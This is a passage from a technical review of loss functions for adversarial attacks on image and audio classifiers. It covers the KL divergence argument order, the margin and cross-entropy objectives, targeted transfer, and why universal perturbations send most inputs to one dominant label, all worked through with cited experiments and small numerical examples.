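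Under an $L_2$ budget, the perturbation that maximises the quadratic form lies along the eigenvector of $F$ with the largest eigenvalue. With two classes, this eigenvector is parallel to the gradient of the margin. The Fisher approximation therefore gives the same line as the margin loss but doesn't determine which direction along it the attacker should take.

Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, base a one-step attack on this eigenvector but warn that it "gives a straight line, not a direction". They therefore check the true-label loss and reverse the perturbation if the loss hasn't risen. The attack thus needs a label to choose the perturbation's sign, even though the objective used to find the eigenvector doesn't require one.

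For an ImageNet photograph, $F$ would be too large to store. Zhao and colleagues find the eigenvector by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $F$ and rescales it. They compute each product from the gradients of the class losses, without building $F$. Virtual adversarial training also uses power iteration, but estimates each product from the gradient at a slightly perturbed input. Miyato and colleagues found that one iteration was enough for good results.

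The Fisher information can also measure sensitivity. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages its largest eigenvalue over a set of inputs. This needs neither labels nor an attack, and the paper presents it as a complement to attack-based tests. Training a network on Carlini and Wagner's perturbations reduced the average from 2.38 to 0.82. But among four CIFAR-10 networks, a transformer with the second-lowest average (0.61) had the highest PGD success rate (96.97%).

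One reason for caution is that the eigenvalue shrinks when the classifier is confident. Zhang and colleagues bound it by an expression containing the largest value of $p_k(1-p_k)$, which approaches zero as one class takes all the probability. The bound needs an extra factor of two, as the two-class case shows. They interpret a small eigenvalue as a sign of robustness, but confidence can change while robustness stays the same. Suppose a two-class classifier gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Multiplying all its logits by ten doesn't change the label it predicts under any perturbation, but makes the eigenvalue about three million times smaller.

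### What the order of the arguments changes

The two orders of KL give the attack different gradients once the perturbation is no longer tiny. Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, explain the difference by splitting KL into two parts. Let $a$ be the first argument, with logits $u$, and $b$ the second, with logits $v$. Then $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ has the same gradients as

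$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} \bar a_j \bar a_k \left[(u_j - u_k) - (\bar v_j - \bar v_k)\right]^2}_{\text{weighted squared error}} \;\underbrace{-\,\sum_j \bar a_j \log b_j}_{\text{soft-label cross-entropy}}$$

A bar marks a quantity held constant during differentiation. The first part compares the gaps between pairs of logits and produces the whole gradient for $a$. The second part is cross-entropy with a full set of probabilities in place of a one-hot label, and it produces the whole gradient for $b$. The two expressions have the same gradients but different values.

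When TRADES updates the network's weights, both outputs change, so both parts matter. During the attack, the weights and the clean output stay fixed, so only the part that depends on the perturbed output affects the attack.

If the clean output comes first, the squared-error part is constant and the attack follows the soft-label cross-entropy:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j$$

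The KL gradient is the cross-entropy gradient with the clean output in place of the one-hot label. If the classifier starts out almost certain, its clean output is nearly the one-hot vector for the predicted label, so maximising KL is close to maximising ordinary cross-entropy on that label.

If the perturbed output comes first, the attack follows the weighted squared error:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z'_j} = q_j\left(\log\frac{q_j}{p_j} - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\right)$$

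These weights approach zero whenever the perturbed output's probability for any one class approaches 1, whether or not that class is correct. With the clean output first, they approach zero only when the perturbed output returns to the clean one. $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ also grows without bound as the perturbed probability of any class with nonzero clean probability approaches zero, while $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ can't exceed $\log(1/p_{\min})$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest clean probability.

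Papers differ in the order of the two outputs in the KL divergence. *SORA* writes the TRADES penalty with the clean output first, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) puts the perturbed output first. The TRADES paper allows either order. A description that gives only "KL" therefore leaves the attack's objective unclear.

### A large change without an error

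Suppose the first of three classes is correct. The table compares outputs A and B from the earlier cross-entropy example to a change that makes the classifier more certain.

| Clean output | Perturbed output | KL, clean first | KL, perturbed first | True-label cross-entropy | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | (0.99, 0.005, 0.005) | 1.175 | 0.459 | 0.51 → 0.01 | Still correct |
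| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | A: (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.687 | 0.914 | 0.11 → 1.08 | Still correct |
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | B: (0.48, 0.51, 0.01) | 0.530 | 0.867 | 0.11 → 0.73 | Wrong |

With the clean output first, the move toward certainty scores more than twice as much as the error. The calculation is

$$0.60 \log\frac{0.60}{0.99} + 2 \times 0.20 \log\frac{0.20}{0.005} = -0.30 + 1.48 \approx 1.175$$

Almost all of the KL score comes from the two wrong classes. Each of their probabilities falls by a factor of 40, and together they have a weight of 0.40. This drop raises the KL score even though it makes the right answer more probable. Cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.01, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would avoid this change.

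Putting the perturbed output first reverses that ranking. Making the classifier more certain of the first class now scores at most $\log(1/0.60)$, or 0.51. But this order doesn't solve the problem either, because output A still scores higher than output B. Both orders reward spreading the probability evenly, a weakness they share with cross-entropy.

The Fisher approximation is too inaccurate to use for a change as large as the move toward certainty. It gives a KL divergence of 2.11 in both orders of the two distributions, while the actual values are 1.175 and 0.459.

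An attack on a single input can often reach a higher KL by lowering the first class's probability instead of raising it. The move toward certainty widens that class's lead over the others by 4.19 logits. Reducing the lead by the same amount would lower its probability from 0.60 to 0.02 and give a KL of 1.62, with the clean output as the first argument. If both directions are available and the search finds the better one, the attack will cause an error. However, the random start may send the search toward certainty, or the network may make certainty easier to reach.

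A universal perturbation shifts every input in the same direction. Suppose it raises the cat logit on every picture. The classifier then labels many dogs and trucks as cats, and it becomes more confident on pictures of cats. Under cross-entropy, those cat pictures lower the average loss, which the attack is meant to raise. Under KL divergence with the clean output as the first argument, they can raise the average, as the dogs and trucks do. An attack can therefore reach a high divergence partly by making the classifier more confident on inputs of the favoured class, although none of these inputs add to the fooling rate.

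The logit measures have the same problem. If the cat photograph's logits move from 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 to 3.0, −1.0 and −1.0, the probability of cat rises from 0.705 to 0.965. The squared error is 5.0 and the cosine falls to 0.74. The move that changed the label to dog had a squared error of 0.72 and a cosine of 0.94, so the move that raises the probability of cat ranks higher under both objectives.

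These measures can change even when every probability stays the same. Adding 5 to each of the photograph's logits gives a squared error of 75 and lowers the cosine to 0.65, but the softmax output does not change. Multiplying all the logits by ten also leaves the label unchanged, but here the cosine stays at 1, so it doesn't falsely indicate progress. If an attack could bring the cosine down to −1, the ranking of the classes would reverse and the label would certainly change, though a smaller fall doesn't guarantee a new label.

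When the classifier already gets an input wrong, moving its output away from the clean output can make it correct, and all four measures would still reward the change.

### When these objectives are useful

Comparing with the clean output doesn't require the true label, which is an advantage when labels are scarce. Virtual adversarial training can therefore use unlabelled images, and Miyato and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with only 4,000 labelled examples. Their network had a test error of 14.87%, compared with 18.56% for the same network trained with random perturbations, which had the same purpose but weren't chosen to change the output the most. The TRADES penalty doesn't depend on the true label either, so it can also use unlabelled data.

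A lack of labels is a weak reason to choose KL for an attack. Cross-entropy and the margin can use the classifier's own prediction as the label, and they give the search a clear direction from the start.

The stronger case for these objectives is that they detect instability that leaves the label intact. Output A gets the right label, but the classifier's certainty has dropped from 90% to 34%. Anyone who relies on the probabilities would want to know that a small perturbation can do this, and robust accuracy doesn't show it. A perturbation that makes the classifier much more certain is also a sign of instability. If the aim of training is a stable output, it makes sense to penalise changes in both directions.

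*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation for a widely used library, makes this distinction for its implementation of the virtual adversarial method. The method maximises KL with the clean output as the first argument. Its purpose is to produce training examples that make the output smoother, and according to the documentation it isn't intended to cause misclassification.

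### Comparing KL with cross-entropy

To find out which objective makes the stronger attack, one would use both to attack the same fixed network, with the same search method and budget. The experiments closest to this instead train a separate network with each attack and then test those networks.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) made the most careful of these comparisons in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with PGD attacks that maximised either cross-entropy or KL, written with the perturbed output first. They did this for ordinary adversarial training, whose loss is the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, and for TRADES. The table gives accuracy under a combination of AutoAttack and a multi-targeted margin attack.

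| Training loss | Extra unlabelled images? | Trained with cross-entropy attack | Trained with KL attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | No | 50.80% | 48.53% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | 58.41% | 56.89% |
| TRADES | No | 52.76% | 51.91% |
| TRADES | Yes | 58.98% | 59.45% |

Cross-entropy did better in three of the four cases. Its advantage is clearest in ordinary adversarial training without extra images, where the gap of 2.27 points is about ten times the standard deviation that Gowal and colleagues measured across repeated cross-entropy training runs. The network trained with KL was less robust but had higher clean accuracy (88.21% compared with 84.85%), as one would expect from training against a weaker attack. The gaps for TRADES are smaller and go in opposite directions.

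A weaker attack is only one possible explanation, because an objective can affect training in other ways. The margin is a strong objective for testing, but when Gowal and colleagues used it in ordinary adversarial training without extra images, robust accuracy was only 48.79%. The network resisted the margin attack partly because training had made its gradients less useful. TRADES can have this problem too. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that some training runs, but not others with the same settings, produced networks that looked much more robust under ten steps of PGD than under AutoAttack, mainly because Square Attack succeeded where PGD failed.

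More recently, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, proposed combining the two objectives by maximising $\mathrm{CE}(y) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. They blame cross-entropy alone for "pseudo-attacks", perturbations that raise the loss without changing the label. But output A is a pseudo-attack by their definition, and it scores higher than output B on both terms of the sum.

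The combined objective is also closer to cross-entropy than it looks. Its weights on the perturbed logits are

$$\left(q_j - \mathbf{1}[j = y]\right) + \left(q_j - p_j\right) = 2\left(q_j - \frac{\mathbf{1}[j = y] + p_j}{2}\right)$$

The gradient of the combined objective is twice the gradient of cross-entropy with a soft label halfway between the true label and the clean output. For an input that the classifier gets right with high confidence, that soft label is almost the true label, and the factor of two doesn't affect signed steps. The cross-entropy term fixes the zero gradient at the start and gives the search a direction. If the clean output is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and the first class is the true one, the attack lowers that class's logit unless its probability has risen above 0.80.

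Wei and colleagues report large gains from training with this objective. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 was 62.37% for a network trained with cross-entropy alone, 64.93% for TRADES and 70.15% for the combination. TRADES uses a different training loss as well as a different attack, so comparing the combination with it doesn't isolate the effect of KL. Varying the weight on the KL term from 0.1 to 2.0 changed the results only slightly. If KL were responsible for most of the gain of nearly eight points over cross-entropy, a twentyfold change in its weight would probably have changed the results more.

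They also plot the classifier's confidence, which stays high for many images perturbed by Carlini and Wagner's attack. They take this as confirmation that pseudo-attacks exist. But the plotted confidence is the probability of whichever class the classifier predicts, so a high value could equally come from a confident error.

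## How does the loss change the perturbation and the wrong label it reaches?

The loss influences which wrong label the classifier chooses and how low it ranks the correct one, as well as the size of the perturbation and the parts of the image it changes. The success rate doesn't measure the first two effects. A cat labelled as a dog counts the same as a cat labelled as a truck, whether cat is now the classifier's second choice or its last.

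### Why untargeted attacks usually end in a similar class

For the cat photograph, the dog logit is 1.0 below the cat logit and the truck logit is 3.0 below it. If the logits changed linearly with the pixels, the smallest $L_2$ perturbation that brings a wrong class $j$ level with the true class would have length

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\left\|\nabla_x (z_j - z_y)\right\|_2}$$

If the gradients for dog and truck are about equally long, truck needs a perturbation three times as large.

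Untargeted losses usually lead to the wrong label that needs the smaller perturbation, because the margin loss raises only the score of the strongest wrong class and cross-entropy puts the most weight on raising that score. Under cross-entropy, a step that makes one wrong class, such as dog, more probable relative to another, such as truck, also gives dog a larger share of the weight in the next step. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes an untargeted attack as a targeted attack on the easiest label.

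The easiest wrong label to reach tends to be a similar class. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) used the DLR loss to attack 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. On average, a network mislabelled 225 cars, 135 of them as trucks, and 362 planes, 162 of them as ships. Planes and ships have different shapes, but their pictures often have similar backgrounds.

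In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) made perturbations on one network and recorded the wrong labels that other networks gave the perturbed images. In 71% of cases, the new label was among the five classes that the other network had ranked highest for the clean image. When the picture showed a dog, the new label was another kind of dog 84.6% of the time, although dogs make up only 130 of the 1,000 classes. The attacks targeted a selected class on the first network, so these results show which labels images get when they miss that target, but not how the loss affects the label. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign.

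### What a distant target costs

The least-likely-class attack instead picks the class with the lowest logit on the clean image, which is truck in the example, and minimises the cross-entropy for that class.

In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation* (2020), Zhang and Wu measured how much harder it is to target classes that the classifier ranks low. They attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional ImageNet network, using Carlini and Wagner's method with its margin extended to several targets. Each attack had to put five chosen classes at the top of the ranking in a chosen order. The perturbation's average $L_2$ size was 0.75 when the targets were the five wrong classes that the classifier already ranked highest, and 2.25 when they were the five lowest-ranked classes. Both attacks always succeeded with 1,000 gradient steps for each value of the constant $c$, but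 with 30 steps the success rate was 93% for the highest-ranked targets and 13.4% for the lowest-ranked.

Choosing targets by the meaning of their names made less difference to the size of the perturbation, which was 1.43 for the most similar names and 2.15 for the least similar. The classifier's ranking is thus a better guide to how large a perturbation a target needs than a person's idea of similarity.

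### How far the true class falls

Zhang, Benz and colleagues proposed a measure called interest class rank in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022). It is the position of one class when the logits are sorted from highest to lowest after the attack. In an untargeted attack, this is the true class, and a higher number means a stronger attack. In a targeted attack, it is the target class, and the best possible rank is 1. If the true class has rank 20, it is outside the top ten but still in the top thirty.

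The table compares losses on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images, 20 steps and an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Its last column gives the average rank, on the clean image, of the label the attack reached.

| Loss | Success rate | Rank of the true class after the attack | Clean rank of the new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 100% | 391 | 21 |
| Least-likely class | 99.2% | 491 | 889 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 753 | 160 |
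| Relative cross-entropy | 100% | 1,000 | 571 |

The success rates are almost identical, but the margin loss reached the nearest labels and moved the true class down the least. Another table in the paper gives the margin loss a rank of 56 instead of 391, so the exact value is doubtful, but both values are below that of cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy soon concentrates on one wrong class, so it doesn't push the true class to the bottom. Once that wrong class has nearly all the probability, the weights are close to −1 for the true class, +1 for the wrong class and 0 for the other 998, so nothing raises those 998 above the true class. The least-likely-class attack, by contrast, stops pushing the true class down because its weight on that class is the class's own probability, which soon approaches zero.

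Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed relative cross-entropy, which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \mathrm{CE}(y) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{CE}(k) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k - z_y$$

The softmax normaliser cancels, as it does in the margin, leaving the average logit minus the true class's logit. The logit weights are therefore $1/K - \mathbf{1}[j=y]$ throughout the search. For the cat photograph, they are −0.67 for cat and 0.33 for both dog and truck. With a thousand classes, they are −0.999 for the true class and 0.001 for every other class.

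This loss doesn't push the input toward any particular wrong label, so the label it reaches is close to arbitrary. A wrong label chosen at random would have an average clean rank of about 500. The drawback is that the attack starts more slowly, because it doesn't move toward the nearest boundary.

Relative cross-entropy also pushes the true class furthest down the ranking when the perturbations are applied to other networks. When Zhang and colleagues tried the same perturbations on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, all three untargeted losses changed 75% to 77% of the labels. The true class's average rank was 15 for the margin, 34 for cross-entropy and 72 for relative cross-entropy. These ImageNet results are for undefended networks at four times the conventional $L_\infty$ budget, and a defended network with a tighter budget would allow only much smaller differences.

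### Choosing the whole ranking

An attacker can specify which classes should replace the true class, rather than only lowering the true class's score. Zhang and Wu construct the desired output and minimise its KL divergence from the actual output, together with the perturbation's size. In the desired output, the first target class has a logit of 10, the second 9.7, the third 9.4 and so on. Every other class has a logit between about −1 and 1, depending on how close its name is in meaning to the targets' names.

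Suppose three of a thousand classes are targets, and all the other logits are zero. Softmax then gives the targets probabilities of 0.428, 0.317 and 0.235, and the remaining 997 classes share 0.019. Unlike the divergence from the clean output, this objective has a fixed end point, because at its minimum of zero the ranking is exactly the one the attacker chose.

With ten random targets on ResNet-50, the KL attack succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the extended margin. Its perturbations were also smaller, with an average $L_2$ size of 3.45 versus 5.99. On a third network, both attacks succeeded almost every time, and the KL perturbations were still 30% smaller. Both attacks largely failed with 20 or more targets.

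### Why targeted cross-entropy stalls

Targeted attacks are harder when the perturbation has to work on a network the attacker can't inspect. The attacker computes the perturbation on a source network and hopes it transfers. The two networks have different decision boundaries, so transfer is more likely if the perturbation pushes the input well past the source network's boundary. Cross-entropy is poorly suited to this because its gradient shrinks once the source network is confident in the target label.

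Li, Deng and colleagues, in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack* (2020), connected this to momentum, which transfer attacks use to combine each new gradient with earlier ones. Late in the search, they found, successive perturbations become nearly identical, so the attack stops adapting. They replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance between the rescaled logits $u$ and the one-hot target $v$:

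$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

Shifting $v$ slightly keeps the distance finite. Near the target, the denominator becomes very small, so the gradient grows instead of fading. The attack also uses a triplet loss, which penalises an output unless its angle to the target label is smaller than its angle to the true label by a set amount.

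Li and colleagues took six undefended networks and attacked each one with perturbations built on the other five. The average targeted success rate rose from 29.1% with cross-entropy to 35.9% with the Poincaré distance and 38.0% with both changes.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, objected that the growing gradient overshoots. The Poincaré and triplet losses did worse than cross-entropy when the source networks had very different designs. They also pointed out that most studies stopped after 20 steps or fewer, long before targeted attacks converge. They instead maximise the target's logit, $z_t$, whose weight is always 1.

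Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared these losses over longer searches in *Logit Margin Matters* and added one that divides all the logits by a temperature $T$ before computing cross-entropy. The margin between the target logit and the others can then grow $T$ times as large before the loss saturates. The table gives targeted success, in percent, for perturbations made on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121.

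| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| Poincaré and triplet | 27.9 | 51.2 | 54.8 |
| Target logit | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| Cross-entropy, $T = 5$ | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 |

The gap between cross-entropy and the target logit is widest for distant targets. When the target was the class ranked second on the clean image, cross-entropy succeeded 77.4% of the time and the target logit 83.7%. When the target was the class ranked last, the rates were 7.0% and 52.4%. Raising the temperature to 10 brought the last figure to 62.5%.

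A shrinking gradient probably isn't the whole explanation, since these attacks take signed steps that don't depend on the gradient's size. The gradient's direction also changes. As the target's probability nears one, cross-entropy puts most of its remaining weight on the few strongest rival classes, much as the margin does. Zhao and colleagues found the margin consistently worse than the target logit, even though the gradient of an uncapped margin doesn't shrink in this way. Those rivals may be particular to the source network, so lowering their logits may not help on another network.

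A high temperature spreads the weight evenly over all the rivals. As the temperature goes to infinity, the weights approach the same proportions as in a targeted version of relative cross-entropy, and with a thousand classes they nearly match those of the target logit. The success rates are similar too, at 72.3% for $T = 100$ and 71.8% for the target logit.

### Where targeted transfer stands

The broadest recent comparison suggests that losses computed on a network's output are no longer improving much. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made targeted attacks using ResNet-50 and tested them on seven other undefended networks and five defences. Excluding ResNet-50 itself, which the published averages include, the average success rates are 4.3% for the Poincaré and triplet losses, 11.2% for the target logit and 11.0% for the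 attack of Weng and colleagues.

Changing other parts of the attack produced much larger gains. Clean Feature Mixup, which mixes the image's internal features with those of other images during the search, averaged 32.4%. The method from *Everywhere Attack* (2025), which attacks many regions of the image at once, averaged 36.4%. L2T, the best input-transformation method, averaged 53.0%.

The losses' low success rates partly reflect the setup. By default, Wang and colleagues combined the losses only with momentum, whereas Weng and colleagues also resized and padded the image at random, a step Zhao and colleagues had found important for targeted transfer. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on internal features consistently transfer better than attacks on logits, but their results are mixed, and one attack that fine-tunes features averaged only 6.3%. Neither Clean Feature Mixup nor any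 of the losses they tested succeeded on more than 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained network.

### Smaller perturbations in fewer places

Schwinn and colleagues designed their Jitter loss to make untargeted attacks try more wrong classes. It first rescales the logits so that the largest has an absolute value of 10, then applies softmax to get $\hat z$. Until the label changes, the attack maximises

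$$\left\|\hat z + \eta - Y\right\|_2$$

where $Y$ is the one-hot true label and $\eta$ is fresh Gaussian noise at each step. The noise changes how hard the attack pushes each wrong class, so the search doesn't always follow the same rival. With cross-entropy this wouldn't work, because noise on the other classes' outputs has no effect on the loss.

For a given true-class probability, the distance is also greatest when one wrong class has all the remaining probability. If the true class has 0.34, splitting the remainder evenly between two wrong classes gives a distance of 0.81, and giving it all to one of them gives 0.93. Cross-entropy is 1.08 in both cases.

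Jitter reduced robust accuracy more than cross-entropy, the margin or DLR did on all 19 networks. Its lead over the best of the three was usually about half a percentage point, but reached 13.8 points on one network. On that network, rescaling alone lowered the accuracy under cross-entropy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Switching to the distance made almost no difference, and adding noise lowered accuracy to 7.54%.

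Once the label has changed, Jitter divides the loss by the perturbation's $L_2$ size and keeps a new perturbation only if it also succeeds. Its perturbations averaged 0.19 in size, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the other losses. Cross-entropy changed nearly every pixel, while Jitter mostly changed the salient parts of the image.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest that concentrating on those parts makes the small perturbations possible. But only Jitter had a term that rewards shrinking the perturbation, and such a term would also remove unneeded changes. Separating the two explanations would require adding the same term to cross-entropy.

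### A different direction or a longer search

Some of these differences depend mainly on when the search stops. With a fixed budget, the margin loss left the true class at an average rank of 391. Carlini and Wagner's attack also uses a margin loss, but it shrinks the perturbation until it barely works. Zhang and Wu found that this attack left the true class at an average rank of 20.4 after a short search and 2.6 after a long one. They used a targeted attack, so the comparison with the fixed-budget result isn't exact. The advantage of Zhang and Wu's KL objective with a single target also depended on search length. Its perturbations were 45% smaller than the margin loss's with 30 steps per constant, but only 9% smaller with 1,000.

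Longer searches don't remove the other differences. Targeted cross-entropy gained only 2.5 points when the steps were tripled from 100 to 300, and it still did far worse than the target logit had in 100. Five 200-step restarts of DLR left every network more accurate than a single 100-step run of Jitter did. With five targets and 1,000 steps per constant, the KL perturbations were still 37% smaller than those from the margin loss. The margin and relative cross-entropy losses reached very different labels with the same budget and number of steps. The loss therefore changes the direction of the perturbation and the label it reaches, while the perturbation's size and how far it goes past the boundary depend heavily on the stopping rule.

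## Why does one perturbation send most inputs to the same label?

An untargeted universal attack does not aim for a particular wrong label, yet most of the inputs whose label it changes usually end up with the same label or the same few. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noticed this in 2016 when they graphed the effect of one perturbation on GoogLeNet, a convolutional ImageNet network. They drew labels as points, with an arrow from one label to another if most images of the first class received the second label. The graph fell into separate groups, and within each group nearly all the arrows led to one label. They called these labels "dominant labels" and stressed that their algorithm had found them without being instructed to.

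Zhang and colleagues later attacked VGG16, another convolutional network, with their label-free cosine objective. The perturbation changed 97.4% of its predictions on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and VGG16 labelled 90.1% of all the images "brain coral". An even spread across the thousand classes would give each label 0.1%.

The effect also occurs in audio. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a small convolutional network that sorts short sound clips into 12 classes: ten command words such as "left", "up" and "stop", plus "silence" and "unknown". They built ten universal perturbations with a speech version of the 2016 algorithm, using 100 clips per class and an $L_2$ budget of 0.1. "Left" or "unknown" was dominant for nine of the ten, and for two of those nine both were dominant. With the remaining perturbation,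 92% of the errors went to "up".

These percentages count only clips that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. On average, 37.9% of the initially correct clips changed in this way. In the first run, 46% of the initially correct clips changed label and 91% of those changed to "left", so about 42% of the initially correct clips ended up with that label. The changed labels were about as concentrated as on VGG16, but far fewer labels changed.

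### A shift shared by every input

The simplest mechanism is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, $z_j(x) = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the logit of class $j$ by $s_j = w_j \cdot \delta$. This shift doesn't depend on $x$, so a universal perturbation adds the same $s_j$ to class $j$'s logit for every input.

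Suppose class $d$ has the largest shift. Its lead over any rival $k$ is then

$$(z_d + s_d) - (z_k + s_k) = (z_d - z_k) + (s_d - s_k) > z_d - z_k$$

The perturbation raises the score of class $d$ relative to every other class on every input. An input already labeled $d$ keeps its label, because $d$ already had the highest score and its lead grows. An input with another label may switch to $d$ if the gain is large enough.

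In the table, one perturbation shifts the cat logit by 0, the dog logit by 2.0 and the truck logit by 0.5. The last column gives the label when all the shifts are doubled.

| Picture | Clean logits (cat, dog, truck) | Perturbed logits | New label | Label with double shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 2.0, 3.0, −0.5 | Dog | Dog |
| Cat, more certain | 4.0, 1.0, −1.0 | 4.0, 3.0, −0.5 | Cat | Dog |
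| Cat, close to truck | 1.0, −2.0, 0.8 | 1.0, 0.0, 1.3 | Truck | Dog |
| Truck | −1.0, 0.5, 1.5 | −1.0, 2.5, 2.0 | Dog | Dog |
| Dog | 0.5, 1.5, 0.0 | 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 | Dog | Dog |

With the smaller shifts, three of the five pictures end up as dogs. The third picture becomes a truck, which is possible because truck has a larger shift than cat. An input can move only to a class with a larger shift than its current class, because the gap to any other class grows or stays the same. A perturbation that turns one cat into a dog therefore can't turn any dog into a cat.

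This rules out swaps, but it doesn't guarantee that nearly all inputs get the same label. For example, a linear classifier with logits $z_j = jx - j^2/2$ rounds a number $x$ to the nearest of ten classes, 1 to 10. If the inputs are spread evenly over the classes, adding 1 to each input moves it up one class, unless it is already in the top class. That changes 90% of the labels, but only 20% of the inputs end up in the top class. For one label to get 90% of the inputs, the perturbation must raise its logit relative to the others by more than their lead over it on most inputs.

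The search tends to widen such a gap once it exists. When an attack on a linear classifier maximises the average cross-entropy, the weight on the shift of class $j$ is the average of the per-input weights:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_{ij} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = j]\right) = \bar p_j - \pi_j$$

Here $\bar p_j$ is the average probability of class $j$ over the perturbed inputs, and $\pi_j$ is the share of inputs that belong to class $j$. On clean inputs these are usually close, so the weights start near zero. Suppose there are three equally common classes and the first few steps happen to raise the average probability of dog from 0.33 to 0.60. The weight on dog rises from 0 to 0.27, so the next step pushes harder toward dog. The 2016 algorithm, which computes pushes image by image, has a similar tendency, because once the probability of dog has risen on every image, the smallest push that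 changes an image's label is more likely to change it to dog.

The reasoning above is exact only for linear classifiers. In a deep network, the same perturbation shifts the logits of different images by different amounts. Inputs already classified as $d$ still keep that label if $d$ has the largest logit shift on every input, even if the size of that shift varies. Whether real networks come close to meeting this condition is an empirical question, and most tests of the rival explanations provide evidence on it.

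### Does the dominant label fill more of the input space?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which would make them easy to reach from anywhere. If so, random noise should reach them too. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the validation images, 42.7% of the labels changed, but only 50 of the 50,000 images became "brain coral", which is the 0.1% one would expect by chance.

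Vadillo and colleagues generated a million random sounds, drawing every value uniformly from the allowed range, and the classifier labelled all of them "silence". But "silence" was not the dominant label in any of their experiments.

The speech test is the weaker of the two, because random sounds are nothing like speech and a label could fill most of the space while being rare around real recordings. Adding noise to real images does test the region around real inputs, but random noise is unlikely to point in one particular direction. In a linear classifier with $n$ input values, a random perturbation typically shifts a logit only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as much as a perturbation of the same length along that logit's weight vector, or about 1/388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. "Brain coral" could therefore lie just across a boundary from almost every image, in one direction, and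 random noise would hardly ever reach it. These tests refute the idea that the dominant label has the most volume, but it could still be close to most inputs.

A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the volume explanation. They built perturbations from the images of a single class and tested them on images of all classes. The fooling rate fell only slightly, and repeated runs with the same training class mostly produced the same dominant label. Switching to another training class changed the dominant label, even though the network and the regions its labels occupy stayed the same.

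### Feeding the perturbation to the classifier by itself

A perturbation has the same format as an input, so a classifier will label it on its own. Zhang and colleagues did this with their VGG16 perturbation and compared its logits with the average logits of the perturbed images. The two sets of logits matched almost exactly, with "brain coral" highest in both. They concluded that the perturbation, though barely visible, contributes more to the network's response than the image does.

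A linear classifier with a large common shift would produce the same match. The perturbation's own logits would be $s_j + b_j$, and the average logits of the perturbed images would be $s_j$ plus the average clean logits, so a large enough $s_j$ would make the two similar. A deep network need not behave this way, so the match is good evidence that VGG16 behaves, on average, as the simple mechanism predicts.

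To see where in the network this happens, Zhang and colleagues took 100 images and compared the response to each perturbed image, layer by layer, with the responses to the image alone and to the perturbation alone. In the first few layers, the response to the perturbed image was more similar to the response to the image. In most later layers, it was more similar to the response to the perturbation. At the final layer, the similarity to the perturbation and the fooling rate both rose as the search went on.

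*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, an earlier paper from the same group (Zhang, Benz and colleagues), introduced this way of decomposing an adversarial example, which correlates the logits of a sum with the logits of each part. As a check, the group superimposed 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs and gave the sums to VGG19. In 445 cases the sum kept the label of one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases it was the photograph whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's.

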